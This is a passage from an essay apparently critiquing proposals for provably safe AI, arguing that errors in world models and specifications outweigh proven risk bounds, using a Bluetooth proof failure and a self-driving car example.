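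The main objection is that errors in the model and the specification will matter far more than anything the proof covers. The probability of harm is at most the proven limit plus the probability that the model or the specification is wrong in a way that matters. If the proof limits the risk to one in a billion, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model leaves out something important, the overall limit is about 1 percent. A proof a million times weaker would raise it only to 1.1 percent. The Bluetooth proof failed because of this kind of error, although its author had to model only two devices exchanging a key.

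Dalrymple and colleagues say it is hard to write a specification without leaving a substantial gap between what it states and what people intended. They suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them. They also want the specification to reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. But Villa and colleagues note that users, developers and regulators may disagree about what counts as helpful or harmless, and a proof can't settle that disagreement.

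Bridges are an encouraging precedent for modelling, but a bridge's load doesn't change its behaviour because an engineer has certified the bridge. By contrast, Dalrymple and colleagues describe how a self-driving car might pass a million miles of tests and then become less safe because other drivers, once used to it, drive more aggressively around it. They use this example to show the limits of testing, but a world model would also have to predict how the other drivers' behaviour changes.

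They recommend that the model err on the side of caution where possible by allowing for more effects than will really occur. For example, a traffic model could include anything other drivers could physically do. A safety proof based on it would remain valid however people changed their driving, but such a proof might be possible only for a car that stays parked.
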